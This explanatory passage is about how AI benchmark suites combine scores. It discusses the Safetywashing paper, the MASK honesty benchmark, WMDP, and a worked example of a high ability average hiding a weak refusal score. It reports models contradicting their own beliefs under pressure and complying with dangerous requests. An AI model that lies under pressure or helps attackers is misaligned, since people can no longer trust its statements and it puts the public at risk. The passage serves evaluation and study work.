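Many safety tests largely repeat what the ability tests measure, so including them in the average adds little new information. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with the first principal component of their scores on ability benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. The researchers recommended that safety research aim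 at goals measurably separate from general ability.

Later work tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy, because a test can mark a false statement as dishonest when the model doesn't know the answer. The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. Averaging accuracy and honesty would have hidden this difference and raised the larger models' combined scores because of their accuracy.

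A high score on a test can be good or bad depending on the test's purpose. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons, including chemical and biological ones, so a high score is a warning to a safety team. But in the four-ability version of the Epoch index, WMDP's chemistry and biology sections help define the scale for scientific knowledge, where a high score raises a model's estimated ability. Both uses are valid, but a combined score that mixes them has no clear meaning.

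Separate measures don't solve the problem of compensation, in which strength on one test makes up for weakness on another. Suppose a suite has nine ability tests and one test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests:

| Model | Each ability test | Refusal of dangerous requests | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 85 |
| B | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Model A ranks first although it complies with 60% of the dangerous requests. Letting a high score offset a low one is reasonable for maths and coding if a user does some of each. It makes little sense here, because being better at maths doesn't make model A's help to an attacker less harmful, and may make it more harmful.

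Increasing the weight of the refusal test would put B first in this example, but a model with high enough scores on the other tests could still make up for a poor refusal score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding made-up answers, so a model that fell from 90 to 50 on that measure would lose only 2 points overall. A publisher can keep high scores on other tests from offsetting poor safety results by reporting safety separately or by requiring a minimum safety score before ranking a model.

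Checking whether a model meets a minimum standard takes a large and well-targeted test, because the failures that matter may be rare. A model that complies with 1% of dangerous requests has a 13% chance of refusing every request in a random sample of 200. Attackers can also try many approaches and repeat the one that works, so a model's weakest point may matter more than its average over any number of benchmarks.
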